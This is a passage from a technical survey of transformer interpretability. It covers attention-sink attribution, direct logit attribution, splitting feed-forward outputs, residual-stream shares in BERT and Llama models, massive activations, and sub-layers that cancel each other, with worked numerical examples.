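The order was much the same on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, except that the attention-weight curve for DeepSeek-7B initially had a different shape when the highest-ranked tokens were removed. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer, contribution weights still did better in most conditions, but by a smaller margin, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became unstable. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU and BoolQ. Accuracy held up to higher removal rates when they used contribution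 weights to choose which tokens to discard.

These are good results, but the removal method favors measures based on value vectors. Setting a value vector to zero leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the other tokens do not receive the removed token's attention. The tests therefore measure how much the vectors matter, not how the model would have processed the text without those words. The ranking also uses absolute contribution weights, so a token that strongly opposes the output ranks as high as one that strongly supports it.

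### Attention sinks

The main tests excluded attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a disproportionate amount of attention in many heads, whatever the text is about. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) measures a sink's strength by counting the heads in which the attention it receives exceeds a threshold.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 71 percent of the attention on average but had an average contribution weight of only 0.14. In the 1B version, the figures were 63 percent and 0.24. For the first token, attention weights explained 8 percent of the variance in contribution weights, while the product of relative length and cosine explained 73 percent.

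Sinks contribute little partly because their value vectors are short. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a sink with a short value vector has little influence on the output even when it attracts a lot of attention, and that only sinks with long value vectors are active.

But direction matters too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, whereas the other tokens' vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Attention to the sink therefore cancels part of what the other tokens supply. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $\kappa$ the length of the other tokens' weighted average and $\gamma$ its dot product with the sink's value vector, the length of the head's output is roughly

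$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 \lVert \tilde v_1 \rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

Suppose the sink's value vector has length 1, the others average to a vector of length 2, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output then has length 2 when the sink gets no attention and length 1 when it gets all of it. The output is shortest, at about 0.81, when the sink gets 76% of the attention, so a head can minimize its output by leaving some attention on other tokens.

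A sink token can oppose the others in this way and still have a positive contribution weight, because the output includes the sink's own vector. When the sink receives nearly all the attention, the output is mostly that vector and points the same way.

Attention sinks seem to do more than absorb spare attention. Even a short value vector can have a large effect if the model adds it to almost every token's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled down the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. They suggest that the sink offsets the small, unwanted contributions of many weakly attended tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) likewise finds that the sink's value vector has a distinct direction and interprets it as a learned subtraction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that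 Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that process sound and video, and describes the vector as a bias that the head adds to all tokens' outputs alike.

This complicates the removal tests. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights did damage more gradually. They conclude that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as important. But under the test's own rule, a ranking is better if removing its top tokens does more harm, so the collapse should count in favor of attention weights.

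Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem. It has several sinks, most of the measures ranked them low, and performance dropped early when the tokens ranked as unimportant were removed. A low contribution weight is good evidence that a token supplied little of the output's content, but the model may still need that token.

### Scoring source tokens and spans against an output direction

When the reference is an output direction, the same split shows which positions raised a token's logit. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this method to explain why GPT-2 and similar models gave one word a higher logit than another, such as "has" rather than "have" after a singular subject.

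In later layers, the vector at a source position contains information from several words, because earlier attention has mixed them. In the invented model, a second-layer head that reads from "cabinet" also picks up the plural that came from "keys". Ferrando and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each position's vector came from each input word, and divided the scores in those proportions. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. If the word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

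This correction is an approximation because it reduces all the computation in the earlier layers to a set of fractions. Both versions were better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words at identifying the words that should determine the answer under the rules of grammar. The correction helped mainly when those words were far from the prediction, as in subject-verb agreement. Comparing the scores with grammatical rules is an indirect test, because a model may reach the right verb in some other way.

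**Conflicting instructions.** Chat models receive a system instruction from the developer and a request from the user, and the two can conflict, as when the developer asks for answers in English and the user asks for French. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) add up each head's scores separately over the tokens of the system instruction and those of the user's instruction. The reference vector for the dot products is the unembedding vector of the first token the model will write. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) had computed similar totals over all layers and heads.

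If the user instruction's total in a head exceeds the system instruction's by more than a small margin, the method multiplies that head's value vectors by 3.5 for the system instruction and by 0.25 for the user instruction. On one benchmark of conflicts between the two, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction from 6.8 to 83.5 percent.

Changing every head worked just as well, at 83.9 percent, so this improvement can't be credited to the attribution scores. The scores did help reduce repetitive, degenerate output, which appeared in 0.02 percent of cases when Zeng and colleagues used them to choose the heads and in 0.29 percent when they changed all heads.

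The scores also share the weakness of single-token logits. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector could change which instruction has the higher total in a head.

**Finding a fact in a long text.** In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question whose answer depended on the sentence's meaning. A head might have to read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", for example. They scored each head by how much it adds to the answer's logit from the hidden sentence, minus what it adds from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the prompt.

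Replacing the query vectors of the top-ranked heads with averages tests the ranking, because it stops those heads from choosing positions by content. On Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads this way reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. When the heads were chosen by the best of the rankings based on literal copying, the overlap fell only to 0.292.

To check whether removing any heads that write the answer would hurt performance, Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that raise the answer's logit mostly from other parts of the text. Performance stayed near its original level.

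More of the gain came from comparing spans than from the dot product. A version that made the same comparison with attention weights alone reduced the overlap to 0.148 on Qwen3-8B. The two versions were about equal on two of the six models, and on Gemma 3 27B the attention-only version was better with 20 heads disabled (0.118 against 0.369). The score is better at finding a useful group of heads than at ranking the heads within it. Of its top ten heads, only two on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma 3 12B were also in the top ten by activation patching, which replaces one head's output at a time and reruns the model.

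### Splitting feed-forward outputs

A feed-forward output splits exactly over neurons. Neuron $k$ has an activation $m_k$ and an output vector $w_k$, one row of the sub-layer's second matrix. Apart from a bias, the output is the sum of the products, so the score against any reference $r$ splits as well:

$$\Big(\sum_k m_k w_k\Big) \cdot r = \sum_k m_k\,(w_k \cdot r)$$

This identifies the neurons that supplied a score. An analyst may also want to know which earlier words or sub-layers supplied it, but the non-linear function makes that harder to determine.

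Consider one neuron with the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose that attention contributes 2 to the neuron's input and the embedding contributes −1. The total is 1, so the activation is also 1. There are several reasonable ways to divide it:

| Rule | Attention | Embedding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation with only that input present | 2 | 0 | 2 |
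| Fall in activation when that input is absent | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ratio of activation to input held fixed | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Softmax of the inputs | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

Under each of the last two rules, the parts add up to the actual activation, but only one of the rules counts the embedding as increasing it. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the softmax rule, which never produces a negative part, so the embedding gets a small positive part even though it reduced the activation.

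The rule can still be useful. Hong and colleagues used it to find and mask the words in a misleading prompt that pushed a model toward false statements. On one set of factual prompts, misleading text had cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 57.5 to 10.2 percent. Masking raised it to 43.1 percent, while an earlier method raised it to 25.7 percent. The earlier method did better on a second set of prompts with one of the smaller models.

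Popovič and Färber instead hold part of the non-linear step constant. In many recent models, a feed-forward sub-layer computes two numbers per neuron from its input, passes one through a non-linear function to get a gate value, and multiplies the other by it. If the gate values are held constant, the rest is linear, so the sub-layer's output can be split over its inputs. The parts add up exactly to the output for the recorded run, although the gate values also depended on the inputs.

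**How linear the sub-layers are.** All this would be unnecessary if trained feed-forward sub-layers were nearly linear. They could be, because the usual activation functions are almost straight lines for large inputs. Mickus and colleagues tested this in BERT by fitting the best linear map from each sub-layer's input to its output, using almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament proceedings. The map left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They called the feed-forward term the main "black box" remaining in their decomposition.

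Newer measurements vary much more. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted the best linear map to each of the 12 feed-forward sub-layers in three small models. The explained variance ranged from 22 to 99.6 percent in GPT-2, from 45 to 99 percent in Pythia-160m, and from 37 to 98 percent in llama-160m. GPT-2 and Pythia have the same width, depth and non-linear function, so the differences between them must come from training. A high figure can also overstate how linear a sub-layer is, because a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate the total.

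Perplexity is a more practical measure. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one feed-forward sub-layer at a time with its best linear map. In GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by 0.38 to 3.7 percent, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9 percent in the least affected of the layers that Balogh highlights and 513 percent in the first layer. The words for which the non-linear step mattered most differed between two sets of Wikipedia articles (the correlation was 0.04), so its importance depends on context.

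Frozen gates reproduce the recorded output exactly, but only for one position in one run, so they are better for dividing up a vector the model has already computed. A linear map fitted to many tokens has some error on nearly all of them, but it gives an idea of how well such a division might apply to other inputs.

### Why the head attended there and the neuron fired

Every split so far treats the attention weights and activations as fixed. The scores can show that "keys" supplied the plural, but not why the head gave "keys" a weight of 0.75.

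For some prompts, the main question is why the model attended to a particular token, and attribution with frozen attention weights does not answer it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". With attention weights frozen, the attribution showed that the model had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it picked that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the attribution likewise traced the answer "B" only to the letter B in the list of options.

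An attention weight starts as a score that is itself a kind of dot product, between the vectors at two positions. If $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ is the vector at the current position and $x_j = \sum_b w_b$ the one at the source, then the score before softmax is, up to a constant factor,

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_a \sum_b u_a W_{QK}\, w_b^{\top}$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Each pair of terms contributes one number. Kamath and colleagues used features as terms, which are directions that a separately trained network finds and that tend to have a recognizable meaning.

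In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at the "Sally" token. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from only the heads' attention calculation, the model named other aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to a feature for correct answers.

This split explains the scores, but after softmax, each position's attention weight depends on the differences between its score and the others. Scores of 2 and 1 give two positions weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 7 and 6. A pair of terms that raises every position's score equally therefore has no effect on the weights, and a position can gain weight because another position's score fell. Kamath and colleagues still had to look for such effects by hand. The split may also be incomplete. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive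 Covariances* (2026), the features recovered from a head left part of its attention scores unexplained.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces the weights and activations back through the whole model. The method starts from direct logit attribution and divides each neuron's credit among the terms in its input. For an attention head, it splits the credit equally among the terms that shaped the query at the current position, the key at the source, and the value vector. The equal split is a convention, though the results changed little under other choices.

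The method was tested on GPT-2 Small with the "Mary and John" prompts. Wang and colleagues had found by intervention that certain earlier heads steer the Name Mover Heads through their queries. The new method found those heads in every case, with a median rank of 1, from a single run of the model.

It also gave the first layer high credit whether or not the prompt involved the task. To separate this general credit from credit specific to the task, Chen and colleagues ran control prompts without the repeated name. On these prompts, heads from the known circuit in the third to seventh layers appeared in the traced paths 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first layer's credit hardly changed.

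## Measured shares of attention and feed-forward sub-layers

Mickus and colleagues made the first measurements of shares in 2022, on the 12-layer base version of BERT. They ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. After each layer, they computed the shares of the input, attention, feed-forward and bias terms in every token's vector, and averaged them over the tokens:

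| Term | Average share |
|---|---|
| Input, i | Largest at first, then falls quickly to 0.045 after the last layer |
| Attention, h | Never above 0.3 after any layer |
| Feed-forward, f | 0.4 or more after most layers |
| Biases and means, c | Largest of the four at layer 11, and up to 0.23 in the output |

The shares sum to 1, so these limits put the feed-forward share of BERT's output at 0.42 or more.

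The decline in the input term fits earlier findings that lower transformer layers do better on tasks about words out of context. The size of the bias term was less expected. Because $c$ is built from the same few vectors for every token, it pushes all of BERT's outputs toward one region of the space. Mickus and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why transformer vectors for unrelated words tend to point in similar directions.

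Mickus and colleagues measured two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one trained further to find names in text and the other to answer questions about a passage. In both, the input and bias terms had much lower shares than in the original model, and the feed-forward term seemed to dominate the final vector.

They also correlated the shares in each tuned model with those in the original and found that the attention term had changed the most. Averages alone would not have revealed this, because a term's share can rise at some tokens and fall at others without changing the average. In the name-finding model, the changes were mostly in layer 8 and above, while in the question-answering model the attention term was already quite different in the first layer. The shares in the two tuned models did not correlate highly with each other either. Shares measured in one trained version of BERT therefore may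 not hold for another.

### Does a low share make attention less important?

Mickus and colleagues concluded that attention should be less central to research on transformers. They asked whether anyone can explain what a model does by studying attention alone if attention accounts for only 30 percent of the model's vectors.

The answer is probably no, but the 30 percent is weak evidence for it. Suppose the residual stream at some position is zero, attention adds (0, 1), and the feed-forward sub-layer then adds nine times its input, (0, 9). The shares are 0.1 for attention and 0.9 for feed-forward. But without the attention output, the feed-forward output would be (0, 0), so the whole vector depends on attention. A low attention share can mean that attention did little, or that the feed-forward sub-layers added a lot based on its output.

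A high attention share would also have been inconclusive, because attention copies vectors from other positions, and feed-forward sub-layers at those positions helped to build them. An attention share of 0.9 could consist largely of the output of earlier feed-forward sub-layers.

BERT's extra normalization of attention outputs and the value-vector biases counted in $c$ probably also explain some of the gap between the two terms. The ceiling of 0.3 applies to averages, so a term's share can exceed 0.3 at individual tokens. For example, a term with a share of 0.5 at half of the tokens and 0.1 at the other half averages 0.3.

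In Mickus and colleagues' experiments, the attention term was better for telling word senses apart and the feed-forward term was better for recovering masked words, so neither term should be ranked above the other in general. The shares show that BERT's feed-forward sub-layers contributed more to its vectors than its attention sub-layers did. A study limited to attention therefore leaves out much of what makes up the vector.

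### Lengths and cosines in decoder models

BERT is a poor guide to current language models because most of them are decoders that predict the next token and normalize before each sub-layer. Csordás and colleagues studied decoders from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They measured the length of each sub-layer's output relative to the stream just before it and the cosine between the two, but did not compute shares. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on 10 random school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

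The relative length of the outputs was fairly steady through the first half of the network, then dropped sharply near the middle. The drop was largest for attention. Relative length rose again only in the last few layers.

The cosine changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as the model gathering context from neighboring tokens. It was then mostly positive for a stretch, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turned positive, which suggests that the layers switched from erasing what was in the residual stream to strengthening it. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final predictions from this depth.

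Some decline in relative length is to be expected. In an untrained model, every sub-layer receives a normalized input, so all outputs have about the same length. If their directions are unrelated, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of outputs, and the next output's relative length after $n$ of them is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

if we ignore the embedding. For the 160 sub-layers of Llama 3.1 70B, this gives 0.16 after 40 sub-layers, 0.11 after 80 and 0.09 after 120. Training could offset the decline by giving later layers larger weights, but most training procedures include a penalty on large weights that discourages this. The formula has no step at 80, however, so accumulation alone doesn't explain the sharp drop near the middle.

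Csordás and colleagues' two reservations about reading cosines this way both apply here. Features can overlap, and erasure can hide new writing. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and a sub-layer adds (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, although nine tenths of the sub-layer output's squared length lies in a direction the stream did not contain. The negative cosines in the first half are therefore compatible with a lot of new writing.

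The change in cosine was more consistent across models than the drop in length. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern of cosines in every Llama and Qwen model they tested. The drop in length also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, but it was smaller in the Qwen 3 models, especially the 14B version. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers contributed less than late ones.

Short outputs can still be important. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the predictions for the current token about as much as skipping earlier layers did.

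**From lengths and cosines to shares.** These two numbers determine a sub-layer's share of the stream just after it. If $r$ is the relative length of the output and $\theta$ its angle to the stream before it, dividing the share's numerator and denominator by the squared length of that stream gives

$$\mathrm{share}(t) = \frac{r^2 + r\cos\theta}{1 + 2r\cos\theta + r^2}$$

Some invented values show what to expect:

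| Relative length | Cosine with the stream before | Share of the stream after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.010 |

The output in the first row is three times as long as the one in the second, but its share is only twice as large because it partly opposes the stream. A share is negative only when the cosine is negative and its absolute value exceeds the relative length. A sub-layer can therefore erase some of the stream, as many in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B seem to, and still have a positive share of the result.

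Shares of the final vector also depend on everything that later sub-layers add, so this formula does not give them. The BERT figures are not directly comparable with the formula's results, because each figure combines all the attention or feed-forward outputs up to a given layer.

### The first token

Averages over tokens can combine positions whose vectors differ in length by a factor of hundreds. In many decoders, the vector at the first position becomes very long in the early layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that it reaches 310 times the normal length at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B.

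The extra length is concentrated in a few coordinates, whose values researchers call massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to particular sub-layers in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward sub-layer of layer 2 writes them into the stream, and the feed-forward sub-layer of layer 31, the second to last, adds nearly opposite values that cancel them. The sub-layers in between typically change these coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The same happens at some delimiters, such as periods and newlines, but not at most other tokens.

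A feed-forward sub-layer can single out so few tokens because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. For these coordinates in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Doubling the input's component along $s$ makes the output four times as large. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together.

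The details differ between models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in Qwen3-4B the massive activations arise in layer 7, mainly in the feed-forward sub-layer, and that the normalization before it helps set their size. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that these activations emerge after certain feed-forward sub-layers and persist in the residual stream, but finds that an explanation proposed earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

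Shares at such a position are almost the same for every prompt. If one sub-layer's output is 300 times as long as the rest of the residual stream, its share lies between 0.996 and 1.004, whatever the direction of the rest. Through most of the network, a single feed-forward sub-layer accounts for almost all of the vector at the first token.

That share carries little information about the text. Qwen3-4B does not add a special start token, so its first token is an ordinary part of the prompt. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that the vector at that position points in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks and hardly changes in later layers.

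### What averages over positions hide

How much the first token distorts an average depends on the order of the arithmetic. Take a prompt of five tokens at a middle layer. Suppose the stream has length 310 at the first token and 1 at the other four, and a sub-layer adds a vector of length 0.3 at each. There are at least three ways to summarize its relative length:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the five ratios | 0.300 |
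| Average of the five ratios | 0.240 |
| Average output length divided by average stream length | 0.005 |

The sub-layer appears to contribute almost nothing when measured by the last method. The distortion shrinks in longer texts, but that method would still give 0.19 instead of 0.3 in a text of 500 tokens with the same vector lengths. An average of shares is less vulnerable than a ratio of average lengths, because dividing by the squared length at each position gives every token the same weight. The average still counts the first token as one case in which a feed-forward sub-layer made nearly all of the contribution.

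An analyst can exclude the first token and any delimiters with massive activations, or report them separately, but the remaining positions still differ from one another. In a hypothetical model that prefers "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", attention has to supply the information that the subject is plural at "cabinet", while at "keys" the word itself is already plural. An average of the attention shares at these two positions would not accurately describe either one.

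Studies of how models recall facts often focus on the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At that position, attention can combine the parts of the name. Neither Mickus and colleagues nor Csordás and colleagues report separate figures for that token, and these figures cannot be calculated from their averages.

The final vector at "Tower" would also be a questionable reference, because the later answer depends on what attention heads read from that position at intermediate layers. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions, predictions at later positions hardly changed. For a subject token, an analyst would therefore do better to measure shares against the residual stream near the middle of such a model.

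The final vector is the natural reference at the last token of the prompt. No later position exists yet, so the layers in the second half matter only for predicting the next token. Their output vectors are relatively short but can still determine the answer if they point along the output direction, so a share measured at this position should be reported with a direct score.

### Correlated updates and changes in rank

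Two studies from 2026 provide other evidence about how sub-layers combine, although neither measures shares. Gahtan and colleagues compared the streams after different layers, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale. They ran 16 decoders on 10,000 web texts and averaged the vectors over the tokens of each text. From the similarities between all pairs of layers, they computed an effective depth, which can be written as

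$$D = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{sim}(l,m)}$$

If the streams after all $L$ layers were unrelated, $D$ would be $L$. If they were all the same, it would be 1.

Even a model whose layers all do completely different things would have a low effective depth, because each stream contains the earlier ones. If every layer adds an unrelated update of the same size, the similarity between the streams after layers 16 and 32 is 16/32, or 0.5. In general it is the smaller layer number divided by the larger. Adding up these fractions gives

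$$D = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 for any number of layers.

Fifteen of the 16 models were 20 to 44 percent below this reference. The gap remained when Gahtan and colleagues adjusted the reference for the actual sizes of the updates and for the embedding, but disappeared when they adjusted it for the measured similarity between updates. They conclude that the layers' updates are correlated. This does not mean that some layers are idle. Versions of the same models with random weights also had low effective depths, so most of the low value comes from adding vectors.

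Correlated updates don't necessarily reinforce each other either. The similarity score is the same for an update and its reverse, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that adjacent layers tend to write opposing vectors in some model families. We therefore can't infer from effective depth whether a layer's share is positive or negative.

The first token affected this measure too. Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference, by about 18 percent, but it fell below the reference like the others when Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging. Llama 3.1 8B was 24 percent below the reference, and this gap grew to 41 percent when they used only the token after the start token.

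**Opposite effects on rank.** *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) compares attention and feed-forward sub-layers by effective rank, which measures how many directions the vectors of a prompt's tokens spread over. The effective rank is 2 if two directions each account for half of the variation, and about 1.06 if one direction accounts for 99 percent and another for the rest.

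In the models Eliasof studied, effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and then rose again. At the layer with the minimum, attention raised effective rank by 5.4 percent on average and the feed-forward sub-layer lowered it by 6.6 percent. The two effects had opposite signs in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks.

Massive activations may partly explain why attention appears to spread information out and feed-forward sub-layers appear to compress it. When one token's vector becomes far longer than the others, most of the variation between tokens lies along one direction, so the sub-layer that lengthens that vector also lowers the effective rank. Qwen2.5-7B has its lowest effective rank around the fourth of its 28 layers, and Sun and colleagues found that the feed-forward sub-layers of layers 4 and 5 produce this model's massive activations.

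Differences in vector length probably do not fully explain the fall in rank. When Eliasof subtracted the average from the tokens' vectors and scaled them to equal length, 91 percent of prompts still had their lowest rank somewhere inside the network, compared with almost 100 percent before. This check does not cover the opposite effects of attention and feed-forward sub-layers. The result also applies to a single layer, so it does not describe what these sub-layers do in general.

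### Do the measurements repeat?

A measurement on one trained model might reflect its architecture, its training data or the random starting point (seed) of its training. Mickus and Vázquez tried to separate these influences with six translation models. Three are the Russian-to-English models, which differ only in their seed. The other three translate into English, one from Slavic languages, one from Indo-European languages and one from a wider mix. Training sets ranged from 5 million sentences for the Russian models to 76 million for the wider mix.

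Mickus and Vázquez saved each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the saved versions on the same 19,425 Russian sentences. For each version, they measured the length ratio and cosine of every term in the decoder's vectors.

The first comparison was between forced decoding, in which the model receives the correct translation and processes it word by word, and beam search, in which it has to find a translation itself. Averaged over all sentences, the measurements from the two methods rose and fell together during training. For every term in every model, the rank correlation between them was above 0.986 and the ordinary correlation was above 0.901.

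This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Both series come from the same model as it learns, so any strong trend during training would make them correlate, even if one were consistently higher than the other. Averages over 19,425 sentences can also agree when the values for individual sentences differ.

For whole test sets, changes in a term's length or angle between two checkpoints often correlated well with changes in translation quality, though the strength of the correlation varied a lot between seeds. For 3,000 individual sentences, the correlations were often much lower, and significance tests suggested that many were spurious. These weaker sentence-level results are the more relevant ones for an analyst explaining a single prompt.

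Mickus and Vázquez then compared how the measurements changed throughout training, using a method that allows for models learning at different speeds. If training data mattered more than the seed, the three Russian models should have resembled each other more than they resembled the rest, but two of them often developed very differently. Tests confirmed the expected pattern in only half of the cases, and they conclude that differences between seeds often rival differences between training sets.

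The results for sub-layer terms were better than that summary suggests. Most tests succeeded when the terms were grouped by sub-layer, while none did when they were grouped by the origin of the information. But three seeds provide only three of the 15 pairs that six models can form, so neither result is very secure.

Gahtan and colleagues' measurements also suggest that some geometric properties are stable within a family of models. Three OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters were all 40 to 41 percent below the effective-depth reference, and their gaps stayed close to that level through most of training. Pythia-1.4B's gap, however, shrank from 44 to 26 percent. Gahtan and colleagues compared several seeds only for untrained models, so the comparison does not show whether training the same model twice would give the same result.

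None of this tests whether the share itself is repeatable. The share is the product of the two numbers that Mickus and Vázquez studied, relative length and cosine, and a product can vary less than its factors. For example, a relative length of 0.8 with a cosine of 0.5 gives a share of 0.4, and so does a relative length of 0.5 with a cosine of 0.8. Average shares also can't be recovered by multiplying average relative lengths by average cosines. If one token has a relative length of 1 and a cosine of 0.2, and another has a relative length of 0.2 and a cosine of 1, both shares are 0.2, but the product of the averages is 0.36. To find out how much shares vary between seeds, an analyst would have to compute them token by token in each model.

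## When sub-layers cancel each other

Suppose one sub-layer writes (10, 0) into the stream, a later one writes (−9, 0), and the rest of the model adds (0, 2). The final vector is (1, 2), and its squared length is 5:

| Term | Vector | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | (10, 0) | 2.0 |
| Eraser | (−9, 0) | −1.8 |
| Everything else | (0, 2) | 0.8 |
| Writer and eraser as one term | (1, 0) | 0.2 |

The first three shares sum to 1, as they should, but it is hard to say what the writer contributed. Its share is 2, although the other sub-layer cancels nine tenths of its output. If the two sub-layers had written (100, 0) and (−99, 0), the final vector and the model's prediction would be the same, but the shares would be 20 and −19.8. The separate shares therefore depend on how much the two sub-layers wrote and erased. The pair's combined share stays at 0.2 because its net output is (1, 0) in both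 cases.

Scores against an output direction have the same problem. Before the final normalization, the writer scores 10 along (1, 0) and the eraser scores −9, which leaves a net score of only 1 to affect the logits.

### Output that other sub-layers use before it disappears

A model can also use the writer's output before erasing it. Suppose the (0, 2) comes from a feed-forward sub-layer between the writer and the eraser. This sub-layer could compute the 2 as a fifth of the stream's first coordinate, which is 10 at that point, or add it as a fixed bias. The terms, the final vector and therefore all the scores are the same in both cases, but the (0, 2) depends on the writer only in the first. Attention heads at later positions may also have read the (10, 0), and their outputs are not among this position's terms.

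The massive activations at the first token follow this pattern. In Qwen2.5 14B, which has 96 sub-layers, Sun and colleagues found that sub-layer 10 writes the huge values and that sub-layers 90, 92, 94 and 95 cancel them. In between, the token's vector is nearly constant, so attention heads compute nearly the same key vector for it on every prompt, which makes the token easy to use as an attention sink. If sub-layer 10's output were 300 times as long as the final vector and had a cosine of 0.1 with it, its share would be 30 and all the other shares would add up to −29, but neither number would reflect the token's use as an attention sink.

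An output can also become redundant without any sub-layer erasing it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a two-layer model that sorts numbers. The experiment removed the first attention output from the stream right after the first feed-forward sub-layer used it as input. The attention output had directly given later sub-layers no information relevant to the decision that the feed-forward output didn't already contain. In a normal run, the attention output stays in the final sum and still receives a score.

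### Clean-up in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream by clearing information no longer needed. Ferrando and colleagues list two kinds of candidates in their *Primer*: attention heads that attend to the current position and write back a negative version of what they read, and neurons whose output weights point strongly against their input weights.

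Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a clear case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a term $t$ is present in the stream $x$ at a given depth with a projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{t \cdot t}$$

The ratio has the same numerator as the share, but its denominator is the squared length of the term instead of the squared length of the whole vector. In the invented example, the writer's ratio is 1 just after it writes and 0.1 at the end, which matches the tenth of its output that is left.

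The head they studied is L0H2 (head 2 of layer 0, counting both from zero). On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for its output stayed at about 1 through the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention sub-layer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that sub-layer had outputs that opposed L0H2's, and together they removed 90.7 percent of it in the median case. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 percent, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

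The two vectors could oppose each other by coincidence. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their value vectors, and changed nothing else. This raised the ratio after the sub-layer from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

To see how erasure affects direct logit attribution, they then scored L0H2 on the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts. They also scored the six erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that depended on L0H2. The two scores had a correlation of −0.702. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of what L0H2 appeared to add.

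L0H2's output happens to favor certain tokens, including "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore that starts some Python method names. Janiak and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of these four tokens on which the model ranked it first. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for example, the model gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top". Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit for this difference, which misleadingly suggests that the head is using the context about the cupboard.

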